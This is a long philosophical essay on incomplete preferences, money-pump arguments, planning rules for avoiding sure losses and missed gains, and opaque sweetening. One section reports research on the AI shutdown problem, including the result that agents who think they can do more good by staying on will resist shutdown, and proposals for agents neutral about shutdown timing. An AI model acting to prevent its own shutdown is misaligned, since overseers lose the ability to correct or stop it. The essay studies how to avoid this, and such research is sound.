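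A different response is to drop the requirement that rational preferences form a complete, transitive ranking, which decision theorists call ordering. In a 1988 exchange, Teddy Seidenfeld argued for keeping independence and giving up ordering, McClennen for the reverse, and Hammond for keeping both. According to the editors' note to the exchange, Seidenfeld tried to show that giving up independence leads to a kind of incoherence in sequences of decisions, and that Isaac Levi's proposal for giving up ordering avoids it.

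Anyone who gives up ordering but keeps consistency has to reject consequentialism, at least if the rule must cover every decision tree. Rejecting it seems reasonable for an agent that can't commit itself in advance. If the agent can either take the egg with the dollar or go on to a choice between the egg alone and the album, it can get the album only by relying on a later choice that might go the other way. This differs from being able to take the album now, even though the reachable outcomes are the same.

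Committees that follow the veto rule also violate consequentialism, even with only two options. David and John can reach the same two pizzas whether they start with mushroom or anchovy, but they keep whichever they start with. With three pizzas, the one they end up with also depends on which of the six possible orders a trader offers them in. Consequentialism forbids this path dependence, so anybody who considers it harmless has already rejected Hammond's first premise.

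The friends could try to satisfy the premise by including their starting point in the outcome, so that "anchovy, having started with mushroom" differs from "anchovy, having started with anchovy". But with an unrestricted domain, they would then have to choose between those two outcomes in a single tree, which is impossible because a tree has only one starting point. Gustafsson notes the same difficulty for any outcome whose description includes facts about the rest of the tree. So adding history to the outcomes can save consequentialism only if the friends give up the unrestricted domain.

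Another reply works better for groups than for individuals. The philosopher Brian Hedden compared a money pump to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two rational players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He argued that if neither player is irrational, a sequence of choices by one person's successive selves need not be irrational either. Gustafsson answers that the players have a dilemma only because they want different things, while the successive selves in a money pump have the same preferences and should be able to coordinate. But a committee's members do want different things. When David and John keep a mushroom pizza although both prefer pepperoni, they have missed a gain, but it doesn't follow that either is irrational.

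### The dispute over coherence theorems

People in AI safety have used arguments like these to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They claim that "coherence theorems" show that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. Since a sufficiently capable system would avoid dominated strategies, they infer that it will maximize expected utility.

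Elliott Thornley, a philosopher whose proposal for AI systems that let people shut them down relies on preference gaps, replied in 2023 that there are no such theorems. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and others don't mention dominated strategies. Arguments about bets that guarantee a loss restrict an agent's probabilities but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. That leaves money-pump arguments such as Gustafsson's, which Thornley doesn't count as theorems because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false.

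Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to this use of the word "theorem". Every theorem has assumptions, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's are also substantive, since they include completeness. If all ten of Gustafsson's assumptions are written down and the conclusion follows from them, the result is a theorem in the ordinary sense. Hammond's result is certainly a theorem, and complete preferences appear in its conclusion but not among its stated premises.

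Shah is right about the word, but the prediction about AI needs a theorem that reaches the right conclusion mainly from the premise that the agent avoids dominated strategies, and whose other premises we can expect a capable system to satisfy. Hammond instead assumes consequentialism and consistency, and gets completeness from a definition. Gustafsson assumes separability, which a system could violate and still be very good at getting what it wants. He says he doesn't see why consequentialism would be less plausible for artificial agents than for others. But if it is a requirement of rationality that people often violate, as he seems to accept, then capable machines might violate it too, especially if they are designed to.

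No proof can show that preferences must be complete from the avoidance of dominated strategies alone. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* uses decision trees adapted from Hammond's to prove that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid both sure losses and missed gains if they plan by a suitable rule. These agents are counterexamples to the claim that only a utility maximizer is safe. Hammond and Gustafsson can still call them irrational for letting options they no longer have influence their choices, but not for ending up with less than they could have had.

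## Planning rules that avoid losses and keep the gaps

Such a planning rule must work for two familiar series of offers. The egg owner can swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, but should never end up with the egg alone. David and John can swap mushroom for anchovy, then anchovy for pepperoni, and should never end up with mushroom.

Always refusing at gaps misses the pepperoni and always accepting loses the dollar, so no fixed habit works in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls this kind of trouble a dynamic choice problem, in which each choice seems well suited to a person's concerns but the series of choices serves those concerns badly.

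### Four ways to choose

The myopic veto rule considers only the current offer and refuses at every gap. The other three ways of choosing involve looking ahead.

A naive planner will start on a plan if no other outcome it can still reach beats that plan's outcome. At the next choice it plans again from scratch. This works for the friends, who see that pepperoni beats mushroom and so accept the anchovy pizza. But an egg owner who sets out to get the album may change plans after getting it, because the egg alone is then just as acceptable.

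A sophisticated planner uses backward induction, predicting its later choices and working backwards from them. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* describes this as the noncooperative solution to a game between a person's successive selves. Backward induction has trouble with gaps because the planner can't predict which of two unranked options it will take. This unpredictability doesn't matter if the planner has a utility function, since tied options are worth the same. Without one, several acceptable choices need not be equivalent in any sense, as *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (2011) points out.

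Wlodek Rabinowicz proposes splitting the problem into cases. If the egg owner would later take the egg alone, they should keep what they have now. If they would later keep the album, they may accept or refuse it now. The owner solves each case, compares the solutions and follows one that no other solution beats, as long as they never have a positive reason to deviate from it.

McClennen recommended resolute planning, which means carrying out the plan chosen at the start. The usual doubt is whether people can do this, but the egg owner only has to keep an album they like as well as anything else on offer.

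| Rule | Where the egg owner may end up | Where the friends may end up |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic veto | Egg with dollar | Mushroom (missed gain) |
| Naive planning | Egg with dollar, album, or egg alone (loss) | Anchovy or pepperoni |
| Sophisticated planning, split into cases | Egg with dollar, or album | Anchovy or pepperoni |
| Resolute planning | Egg with dollar, or album | Anchovy or pepperoni |

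### Thornley's two rules

Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), proposes a policy under which an agent that has turned down an option X never chooses anything it likes less than X. An egg owner who has turned down the egg plus the dollar therefore can't choose the egg alone, and keeps the album.

This policy never requires the agent to act against a preference, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards. Suppose the agent has turned down A, and the policy now forbids B because the agent prefers A to B, leaving only C. Taking C would go against a preference only if the agent preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer A to C, and if it had thought ahead it would have taken A. The proof extends to trees with more outcomes.

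Thornley claims that the policy protects agents from every money pump for completeness, and criticizes the veto rule for missing the gain in cases like the friends' pizza. But the policy can miss the same gain. When the friends decide whether to give up their mushroom pizza, they haven't yet turned down anything better, so the policy lets them keep it.

Thornley's Caprice Rule fixes this by comparing whole sequences of trades. It excludes a sequence if another available sequence gives a result at least as good by every one of the agent's utility functions and better by at least one. The agent then chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. The egg owner can't end up with the egg alone, because making no trades is better, and the friends can't keep mushroom, because making both trades is better.

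The Caprice Rule doesn't require acting against a preference either. As the agent moves through the tree, the set of available sequences only shrinks. If the agent preferred none of them to its plan at the start, it can't prefer any of the remaining ones later. The plan only settles choices that the agent's preferences leave open.

The rule also avoids a loss in Gustafsson's four-offer pump, which is designed to exploit gaps. The egg owner can reach only two unbeaten outcomes, which are keeping the egg for free and getting the album for free. The owner therefore refuses to pay to keep the egg, and then either takes the album for free or refuses every offer. Gustafsson would object that this violates separability.

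The Caprice Rule has a serious drawback for a committee. It lets the friends end up with anchovy, which John likes less than the mushroom pizza they started with. The veto rule would have prevented that outcome.

A committee can get both kinds of protection by applying its veto to whole plans instead of single trades. It considers only plans whose final result leaves no member worse off than at the start, and picks one that no other plan beats. The friends then have to choose pepperoni. No reachable outcome can dominate the result, because any outcome that did would also have passed the veto, and the committee would have chosen it or something better.

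But this solution requires more from a committee than from a single person. An egg owner can stick to a plan without going against any of their preferences, whereas David would go against his by giving up the anchovy pizza. The friends therefore still need a contract or some other way to hold him to the plan.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen's proposed rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, works even for some agents whose preferences are not transitive. It requires only Suzumura consistency, which means that if a chain of "at least as good as" steps leads from X to Y, the agent must not strictly prefer Y to X. An agent's preferences have a completion exactly when they meet this condition.

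Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, gives the example of a teacher who knows three students' scores only roughly:

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats overlapping scores as being on a par. Ann ranks above Bob, because she is clearly better at maths and not clearly worse at English. Bob and Carol rank equally, because each is clearly better at one subject. Ann and Carol are unranked, because neither is clearly better at anything. This ranking is not transitive, but it is Suzumura consistent. (A committee with one member for each subject would have a gap between Bob and Carol instead.)

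Suppose the teacher has one prize to give. If the teacher excludes only students who rank below another, Ann and Carol remain. Under Bradley's rule, strong maximality, the teacher then discards every student who ranks equally with someone already discarded, and repeats this step until no one else is discarded. Bob is discarded because he ranks below Ann, and Carol because she ranks equally with Bob, so Ann gets the prize. Bradley proves that, with finitely many options, this procedure always leaves at least one exactly when the preferences are Suzumura consistent. If preferences are transitive, as a committee's are, the extra rounds discard nothing more.

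Petersen adapts this rule to series of choices. A plan is permissible if it is strongly maximal among the plans still available and no other such plan was more choiceworthy earlier. Once the egg owner has the album, keeping it and swapping it for the egg alone are both strongly maximal. But at the start the album was an acceptable outcome and the egg alone was not, so the owner must keep the album.

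The extra condition only breaks ties, so it never makes an agent act against its preferences. It also leaves the agent at least one allowed option after a mistake, because it compares the remaining plans only with each other. By contrast, Thornley's policy about options already turned down can forbid every remaining option if the agent has carelessly given up something better than all of them.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves six propositions about agents with Suzumura-consistent preferences:

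| Proposition | How the agent chooses | Chance events | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Myopically, by strong maximality | None | No forcing pump works |
| 2 | Naively, by Petersen's rule | None | A plan is acceptable later exactly when it was acceptable before |
| 3 | Naively, by Petersen's rule | Only those whose odds don't depend on the agent's later plans | Same as proposition 2 |
| 4 | By backward induction split into cases, with strong maximality alone | None needed | The agent may still miss gains |
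| 5 | By backward induction split into cases, with Petersen's rule | None | The agent reaches a strongly maximal outcome |
| 6 | By backward induction, with Petersen's rule | Any | Same as proposition 2 |

Proposition 1 holds even for an agent without foresight. If the agent's preferences required every step of a pump, they would form a cycle of strict preferences, which Suzumura consistency forbids. Proposition 2 gives stronger protection. An agent whose view of a plan never changes along the way can end up only with outcomes that were strongly maximal from the start, so it avoids both sure losses and missed gains.

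The teacher's ranking shows how the failure in proposition 4 can arise. Suppose the teacher can give the prize to Ann now, or wait and choose between Bob and Carol. If the teacher would later choose Carol, the teacher is now choosing between Ann and Carol, who are unranked relative to each other. So Carol may win, although strong maximality would pick only Ann from the three. Petersen's tie-breaking condition prevents this.

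Propositions 3 and 6 also assume that the agent's preferences between plans stay the same as it moves through the tree, and that a plan specifies what to do after each chance event, so that the agent can judge it by the possible results and their probabilities. Proposition 6 even covers cases where someone predicts the agent's later choice and acts on the prediction. But Petersen assumes that the agent has precise probabilities, so the results don't cover a committee whose members disagree about the odds.

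Economists had already found that avoiding losses and missed gains requires less consistency than people often assume. *On money pumps* shows that behavior can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps and "maximally opportunist". Behavior with these two properties has to follow a complete, transitive ranking only if it also meets two more conditions. Petersen's *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom* is forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

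### When the offers are uncertain

Wentworth objects that the Caprice Rule requires agents to know which trades are coming, not just to think ahead. When someone offers David and John anchovy in exchange for mushroom, they may not know whether anyone will later offer pepperoni for anchovy. Wentworth thinks small decision trees leave out most of what makes real trading difficult.

Thornley replies that the agent can add chance events to the tree. Suppose the friends think the pepperoni offer will come with probability $q$, and they plan to accept anchovy now and pepperoni if it is offered. If their pizza scores also measure how they feel about gambles, the plan is worth $2q + 3(1-q) = 3 - q$ to David, who values mushroom at only 1. It is worth $3q + (1-q) = 1 + 2q$ to John, who values mushroom at 2. The friends should accept the plan if $q$ is at least one half. If $q is lower, John would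 rather keep mushroom, so the friends have a gap between the plan and keeping mushroom. Whether they may then choose either depends on how they should compare gambles over prizes they can't rank.

An agent may also not know that an offer is coming. If the friends don't know about the pepperoni offer, they may keep their mushroom pizza and regret it later. Petersen points out that an agent with complete preferences can make the same mistake. If it is indifferent between A and B, it may keep A without knowing that B would have led to something better. The mistake comes from a lack of information, not from the agent's preferences.

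This is a good defense of the preferences, but a designer may still want an agent that misses fewer gains. Filling the gaps in advance doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a myopic agent will meet one of two situations, with equal probability. In one, choosing B over A lets it later get an improved A. In the other, choosing A over B lets it later get an improved B. If it chooses A with probability $p$, its chance of missing out is $\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$, whatever $p$ is. If the first situation has a 60% chance instead, an agent that always chooses B misses out only 40% of the time, but it has to look ahead to do better than that.

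The planning rules also need memory, since an agent that forgets its plan becomes a naive planner again. Remembering one plan is easy, but finding a good one may not be. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* describes dynamic programming, which solves a decision tree piece by piece from the end, as at best an auxiliary tool once an agent coordinates its choices over time. If the tree has no chance events, a committee can still save a lot of work this way, because an outcome that loses to another within one branch also loses in the whole tree.

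People who remember what they gave up may seem to keep investing in something just because they have already invested in it. *Choices without preferences* (2025) develops a rational account of choice with incomplete preferences and applies it to this sunk cost effect and to status quo bias.

### Whether the gaps survive

Thornley proposes making AI agents accept shutdown by giving them no preference between shutting down early and late. Such an agent has no reason to spend resources on changing the time, but it can still prefer good work to bad work for any given shutdown time. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the difficulty this is meant to avoid. Under six assumptions from a 2024 paper by Thornley, including transitivity and backward induction, agents that think they can do more good by staying on will prevent shutdown, and those that think the opposite will cause it. By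 2025 Thornley had developed the proposal into "POST-agency", in which agents have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. In 2026 Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to be useful and almost entirely neutral about when they shut down, though these worlds are much simpler than the settings where AI agents now work. *ShutdownMod* (2026) gives a way to turn records of agents' work into tests of whether they stop when told to. Petersen's rule can't solve the shutdown problem alone, since it would let an agent choose a plan that keeps it running, and Petersen agrees that Thornley's further conditions are necessary.

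The proposal would fail if planning well gradually filled the gaps in someone's preferences. Petersen calls this worry trammelling. Someone who has swapped the egg and the dollar for the album will always refuse to swap the album for the egg alone, as if they preferred the album. After enough such choices, they might seem to have a complete ranking.

Petersen answers that agents that know their decision tree never had the ranking. For example, a mule may be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five meters away in a different direction. Once it starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone the other way. In Bradley's terms, its preferences permitted both options and made neither mandatory, even though it chose one.

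Wentworth replies that this just moves the trammelling to the start. He argues that the agent picks a plan arbitrarily and then behaves as if its preferences were complete, and that behavior is what matters for shutdown. He is right about any single run in which the agent knows what is coming. An outcome that no other outcome beats always ranks first in some completion of the agent's preferences, so an observer can find a complete ranking that fits. But that ranking may not predict the next run. If an agent sometimes ends up with A and sometimes with B, and adding a dollar to B doesn't make it choose B every time, no single utility function describes what it does.

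Thornley gives an example of behavior that the Caprice Rule allows but complete preferences don't. An agent swaps A for B, then B for A, and then refuses to swap A for B+, a slightly improved B. With complete preferences, the swaps in both directions would imply that A and B have equal utility, so the agent should prefer B+ to A. The example requires that the agent not count on the later offers, because an agent that knew about all three in advance and simply liked A best could make the same free swaps and finish with A.

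Petersen accepts that some trammelling can occur when unexpected offers appear. The album owner would have to refuse a chance to get the egg back to avoid a loss, even if that chance was unexpected. But trammelling is limited, at least in trees without chance events. If the new offers lead only to outcomes that the agent already knew were available, no trammelling occurs. If they lead to new outcomes, Petersen's bound depends on sorting all the options into groups, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same group but none in different groups. The agent then always remains free to choose between the best options of different groups.

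Many menus can't be sorted in this way. David and John can compare cheese with both mushroom and anchovy, but they can't compare mushroom with anchovy, so cheese would have to be in the same group as both. Money causes the same problem, because the album with a million dollars is probably better than the egg, even if the album alone is not. Petersen's narrower result for these menus is that the choice stays open if the agent can't rank any of the available options against each other and prefers nothing else to any of them.

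## Choosing between gambles when the prizes cannot be ranked

David and John gamble when they swap a mushroom pizza for anchovy in the hope that someone will later offer them pepperoni. To judge such plans, a committee has to compare gambles over prizes that it can't rank. Philosophers disagree about how to do this even in a simple case.

### Two boxes and a dollar

The case comes from the philosopher Caspar Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010). Someone tosses a coin to decide which of two prizes goes into which of two closed boxes, and then puts a dollar in the right-hand box. The chooser sees where the dollar goes but not where the prizes are, and may take one box. They have a preference gap between the prizes, and adding a dollar to either prize doesn't close it. With the Fabergé egg and the wedding album as prizes, the boxes contain:

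| Coin | Left box | Right box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Egg | Album and dollar |
| Tails | Album | Egg and dollar |

Philosophers call this opaque sweetening, because the chooser can see the sweetener but not the prize it was added to. The chooser may clearly take the right-hand box, but philosophers dispute whether they must.

Hare gives two arguments that the chooser must take the right box. First, the dollar counts in favor of the right box, and the chooser knows of nothing that counts in favor of the left. Second, suppose there were only one box, containing either the egg or the album, and the chooser could take it with or without a dollar. They should obviously take the dollar. Taking the box without the dollar gives the same 50% chance of each prize as taking the left box, and taking it with the dollar gives the same chances as taking the right box.

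Hare also gives arguments that the chooser may take either box. If they could look inside, they would have no preference between the contents, however the coin had landed. They know this in advance, so it seems odd to require a preference now.

The argument for the dollar relies on stochastic dominance. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) defines this as the principle that an agent must prefer gamble G to gamble G′ if two conditions hold. First, for every possible outcome X of either gamble, G is at least as likely as G′ to yield something at least as preferred as X. Second, for at least one such outcome, G is more likely to do so. Both boxes have a 50% chance of yielding something at least as good as the egg, and the same is true for the album, but only the right box can yield anything as good as the egg with a dollar.

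The argument for taking either box relies on statewise maximality, the principle that an agent can rationally lack a preference for gamble G over gamble G′ if it can rationally lack a preference for G's outcome over G′'s outcome in every state. A state is one way the chance events could turn out, such as a coin landing heads.

Hare's boxes differ from those in a puzzle of Hedden's that Seamus Bradley discusses in *Pick the sugar*. In Hedden's puzzle, someone who knows what two holiday boxes contain puts $50 in one of them on Monday and chooses a box on Tuesday. They can avoid wasting the money by planning to choose the box they put it in. Planning doesn't help with Hare's boxes because there is only one choice to make.

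### What a committee votes for

Hare leans towards a theory he calls prospectism, which permits an option exactly when some completion of the agent's preferences gives it the highest expected utility. Write $E$ and $A$ for the egg and the album, and $E^+$ and $A^+$ for the same prizes with a dollar. Every completion ranks the improved prizes above the originals, so

$$\tfrac12 u(A^+)+\tfrac12 u(E^+) > \tfrac12 u(E)+\tfrac12 u(A),$$

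and the chooser must take the right box.

A committee reaches the same verdict by voting if its members maximize expected utility and agree on the odds. Suppose one box holds a mushroom pizza and the other an anchovy pizza, and the right box also contains 50 cents for David and John's shared purse. If we treat their pizza utilities as dollar amounts, the left box is worth $2 on average to David and $1.50 to John. The right box is worth 50 cents more to each, so both vote for it.

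If John and David look inside the boxes before voting, they will disagree. John prefers the left box if the right one holds the anchovy pizza, and David prefers the left box if the right one holds the mushroom pizza. So if they start with the left box, they will swap it for the right one only while both boxes are closed. They would even pay a few cents to keep the boxes closed until they had voted. An agent with a single utility function never has a reason to pay to avoid free information.

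Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, object that prospectism requires taking the dollar only when the odds are perfectly balanced. If a die roll gives one prize a five-in-six chance of being in the left box, prospectism permits choosing either box. But when there is only one box, the chooser should take the dollar whatever the odds.

This difference makes sense for a committee. When the odds are unequal, choosing a box is partly choosing a pizza, whereas with a single box the dollar comes with the same pizza either way. But the odds don't have to be exactly equal for the committee to agree. If the left box holds anchovy with probability $p$, the right box is better for David when $p$ is below 62.5% and for John when $p$ is above 25%, so they both vote for the right box when $p$ is between those values. The odds don't have to be exactly equal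 for a single person either, if some larger sum of money would settle the choice between the prizes. That sum limits how far apart the prizes can be on any completion, so a dollar can make up for slightly unequal odds.

Stochastic dominance, as defined above, must be changed before a committee can rely on it. Compare a coin toss between sausage and cheese with a coin toss between pepperoni and anchovy. Both tosses have a 50% chance of yielding something at least as good as pepperoni, since the friends don't rank anchovy at least as high as pepperoni. Both also have a 50% chance of yielding something at least as good as anchovy, and are certain to yield something at least as good as cheese. Only the first toss can yield sausage, so the definition requires the friends to prefer that toss. But the first toss is worth $2 on average to each of them, while the second is worth $2.50 to David and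 $2 to John. The veto rule would therefore let them swap the first toss for the second, but not the reverse.

Under this definition we check one outcome at a time, so we miss that the second toss is certain to yield pepperoni or anchovy. We can fix this by taking every possible list of outcomes and comparing each gamble's chance of yielding something at least as good as one of the outcomes on the list. If one gamble's chance is at least as high for every list, and higher for some list, we can turn the other gamble into it by shifting probability from worse outcomes to better ones. No member loses from this change, and at least one gains. Hare's right-hand box passes this stricter test.

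### Why some philosophers permit either box

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, denies that a person must follow a unanimous verdict of this kind. In her example, a donor is about to deliver cash to either a meals program for the homeless or a school arts program. The donor cannot rank the two donations, even if one comes with a small extra benefit. One office is to the east and the other is to the west, but the donor can't remember which is which. A man with a heavy suitcase is walking east and could use a ride.

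Every utility function in the set that represents the donor's values assigns a higher expected value to driving east. Schoenfield holds that the donor may still go west, because they know that neither direction will lead to a better result than the other. In her view, expected value matters only as a guide to actual value. If a doctor knew that neither spinach nor kale was healthier than the other but still recommended spinach, the recommendation would have nothing to do with health.

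Bales and colleagues defend a similar principle, Competitiveness, under which an action is always permissible if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. They therefore reject Hare's assumption that the chances of the prizes determine what an agent may do.

They also attack Hare's idea that the dollar is a reason to take the right box and nothing favors the left. Suppose you have lost all your clothes in a fire, and a charity offers you two boxes. A coin decides which one holds a voucher for a suit shop and which a voucher for a casual clothes shop. The charity adds a dollar to the right box and, if the coin lands heads, a suit to both:

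| Coin | Left box | Right box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Casual voucher and suit | Suit voucher, suit and dollar |
| Tails | Suit voucher | Casual voucher and dollar |

You would love to have a suit and a casual voucher, and would much prefer that pair to anything involving a suit voucher. Only the left box can give you both, so you should take it. Yet each item in the left box is just as likely to be in the right box, which also contains the dollar. So adding up reasons item by item can give the wrong answer. This is a good objection to Hare's first argument but not to stochastic dominance, which considers whole outcomes and so doesn't favor the right box here.

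Francis and Gustafsson answer the argument about looking in the boxes by pointing out that we can't always adopt the attitudes we know we would have if fully informed. Suppose one gamble pays an extra dollar on heads and another pays it on tails. You know you will prefer one of them once the coin lands, but for now you should be indifferent. So a defender of statewise maximality has to explain why a lack of preference, in particular, should carry over from the informed self to the uninformed one.

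Francis and Gustafsson also argue that caring about outcomes supports taking the sweetener. Suppose someone can't choose between becoming a lawyer, which pays better, and becoming a poet, which is more fulfilling. One gamble makes them a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails, and the other does the reverse and adds a dollar to their salary. Both gambles offer the same chances of fulfillment, but the second pays a dollar more on average. Schoenfield thinks that insisting on the sweetener makes a fetish of expected value. Francis and Gustafsson reply that ignoring it makes a fetish of the overall ranking of outcomes and neglects what makes those outcomes good or bad.

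For an individual, this dispute is hard to settle by appeal to what the person cares about, since that is partly what is in dispute. A committee is an easier case. Schoenfield objects that taking the sweetener gains nothing of actual importance, but the members' utilities represent what matters to each of them, and each expects to gain. Someone could still object that one of the friends will end up with the box they like less. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue against always following people's unanimous expected gains, using a principle about deciding as one would with full information. But that objection concerns fairness or the public good, and neither friend needs to accept it when voting in his own interest.

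### What it costs to permit either box

Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that any plausible theory will violate transitivity if it never ranks one option below another when the first never turns out worse than the second. Suppose we add a third box with the same contents as the right box but without the dollar. The chooser prefers the right box to the third box, because it contains an extra dollar however the coin lands. The third box and the left box offer the same prizes with the same chances, so it is natural to be indifferent between them. By transitivity, the chooser must then prefer the right box to the left.

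Someone who treats both comparisons with the left box as gaps can lose money. They may swap the right box for the left, and then the left for the third, because they wouldn't prefer the contents of the box they give up in either swap. After both swaps, they have lost a dollar for certain. This is the same non-forcing pump as in the egg and album example, with gambles in place of prizes, and a good planning rule can avoid it in the same way.

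A defender might deny that the left box and the third box are equally good. Francis and Gustafsson argue that this is difficult to maintain. Their argument assumes transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which allows an agent to ignore any states in which two gambles have the same outcome. It uses the following gambles on three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
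| 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the previous one only in that poison and a fruit have switched states. Both fruits are clearly better than poison, so no preference gap is involved, and it shouldn't matter which of two equally likely states has the fruit. The agent should therefore be indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. Both gambles yield poison in state 3, so the agent must also be indifferent between "apple in state 1, orange in state 2" and the reverse. The same reasoning applies to the egg and the album if poison is replaced with anything worse than both.

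Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to give up transitivity, the sure-thing principle or the idea that, when all the prizes can be ranked, only their probabilities matter. A committee whose members agree on the probabilities satisfies all three, because each member's expected utilities do. Bader also defends stochastic dominance for prizes that can't be compared, in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017).

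A theory that permits taking either box can also permit excessive caution. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman considers deferentialism, a theory that Hare developed but rejected, which is designed to let the chooser take either box. It would let a collector refuse a coin toss that wins a hundred matchsticks on heads and loses one on tails, even if the collector values every matchstick equally and doesn't mind risk.

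### When the gamble is better than its prizes

Lederman proposes negative dominance, which requires an agent who prefers gamble G to gamble G′ to prefer some possible outcome of G to some possible outcome of G′. The two outcomes need not occur in the same state, so the principle is weaker than statewise maximality. It allows the chooser to insist on Hare's right-hand box, because that box may contain the egg with a dollar and the left box may contain the egg alone. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* shows that the principle is compatible with stochastic dominance.

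But it conflicts with the independence condition of expected utility theory. Lederman's example is Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks. She values each additional marble equally, and each additional matchstick, and is neutral about risk. She has a gap between what she has now and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, and another between what she has and trading two matchsticks for four marbles. We offer to toss a coin to decide which of these trades she makes. By negative dominance, she can't prefer the coin toss to what she has. The following steps show that she must:

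1. A coin toss between winning and losing four matchsticks is worth nothing to Mira, and neither is the same bet with marbles.
2. By independence, a roll of a four-sided die that gives an equal chance of winning or losing four of either is also worth nothing to her.
3. We improve the die by giving her four marbles whenever she loses four matchsticks, and four matchsticks whenever she loses four marbles. She now prefers rolling it to keeping what she has.
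4. Half the time, the improved die gives her four marbles and an even chance of losing either four matchsticks or none, which is as good as four marbles for two matchsticks. The other half is as good as four matchsticks for two marbles.
5. By independence, the improved die is therefore as good as the original coin toss, so she must prefer that toss to what she has.

Lederman finds negative dominance plausible enough to develop a theory that keeps it and drops independence, but has doubts about that theory too. One could instead conclude that rational preferences must be complete.

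Francis and Gustafsson give up negative dominance instead. They imagine a choice between a job that offers $160,000 and 35 days of vacation and a coin toss between two other jobs, one with $100,000 and 55 days and one with $200,000 and 5 days. The coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and vacation linearly should prefer the definite offer. That person might prefer it even if they couldn't rank it against either result of the toss.

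For a committee, negative dominance is clearly false. David and John veto both of the trades that give one of them $1,000 and cost the other $1. But if a coin decides which trade they make, each expects to gain $499.50, so they both vote for it. The preference comes from David's hope of one result and John's hope of the other. (The vote has to bind them before the coin lands, because the loser would veto the trade afterwards.)

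A committee may even approve a gamble that will probably leave everybody worse off. Suppose there is a 60% chance that David and John each lose 10 cents, a 20% chance that David gains $10 and John loses $1, and a 20% chance of the reverse. No result is better for both, and the most likely one is worse for both, but each has an expected gain of $1.74. In *Parity, prospects, and predominance*, Doody objects to prospectism because it sometimes requires choices like this, which are no better than the alternatives in any state and may well be worse. The friends can simply reply that each of them is accepting a probable loss of at most $1 for a 20% chance of gaining $10.

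### Is a missed chance a missed gain?

Jeremy Gillen, an AI alignment researcher, raised a related problem in an online discussion with Elliott Thornley. Suppose an agent has A and can swap it for B, with a 50% chance that someone will later offer A+ for B. Gillen argued that keeping A is dominated. If the offer comes, an agent that swapped can get A+, which it prefers to A. If no offer comes, it still has B, which it doesn't consider worse than A. Someone left with A would also regret missing A+.

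Thornley, whose Caprice Rule permits keeping A in some such cases, replied by distinguishing two relations. One gamble statewise-dominates another if its outcome is at least as preferred in every state and strictly preferred in some state. Agents should respect statewise dominance. Gillen's argument depends on a broader relation, which Thornley calls statewise pseudodominance. One gamble statewise-pseudodominates another if its outcome is strictly preferred in some state and never worse, even if there is a preference gap between the outcomes in other states.

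An agent that always prefers the pseudodominant gamble has cyclic preferences. A single coin toss is enough to show this. Write $E^-$ and $A^-$ for the egg and the album with a dollar less, and suppose that no change of a dollar or two closes the gap between them:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Pseudodominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $A$ | $A$ | Gamble 2 |
| 2 | $A^-$ | $E^+$ | Gamble 3 |
| 3 | $E$ | $E$ | Gamble 4 |
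| 4 | $E^-$ | $A^+$ | Gamble 1 |

In each comparison, the two gambles yield prizes the agent can't rank in one state and the same prize in the other, plus a dollar for the favored gamble. The states stay fixed across comparisons, whereas Gillen suspected that Thornley's cycle depended on matching them up differently each time. A principle meant to stop agents from missing gains therefore exposes them to the most basic kind of money pump. If a trader charges a cent for each swap, the agent will go from gamble 1 to 4, then to 3, then to 2 and back to 1, losing four cents each time around.

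Francis and Gustafsson construct a similar cycle with three gambles on three equally likely states, repairing an earlier attempt by Bader. Hedden finds the same mistake in ethics, where people often define one thing as better than another if it is better for someone and "not worse" for everyone else. This definition also produces cycles if some outcomes can't be ranked, so it should require "at least as good" instead. The problem also affects a stronger principle that Bales and colleagues suggest but don't rely on, which requires agents to choose a competitive action whenever some actions are competitive and others aren't. Applying this principle to the gambles above two at a time produces the same cycle.

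Thornley adds that an agent can have a good reason to keep A. Suppose someone scores careers on love and money. Music scores 10 for love and 0 for money. Accountancy scores 0 for love and 10 for money, which a raise would increase to 11. The person allows any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 for love, with the rest going to money, and prefers one career to another only if it scores higher on every allowed weighting. They therefore have a gap between music and accountancy, with or without the raise.

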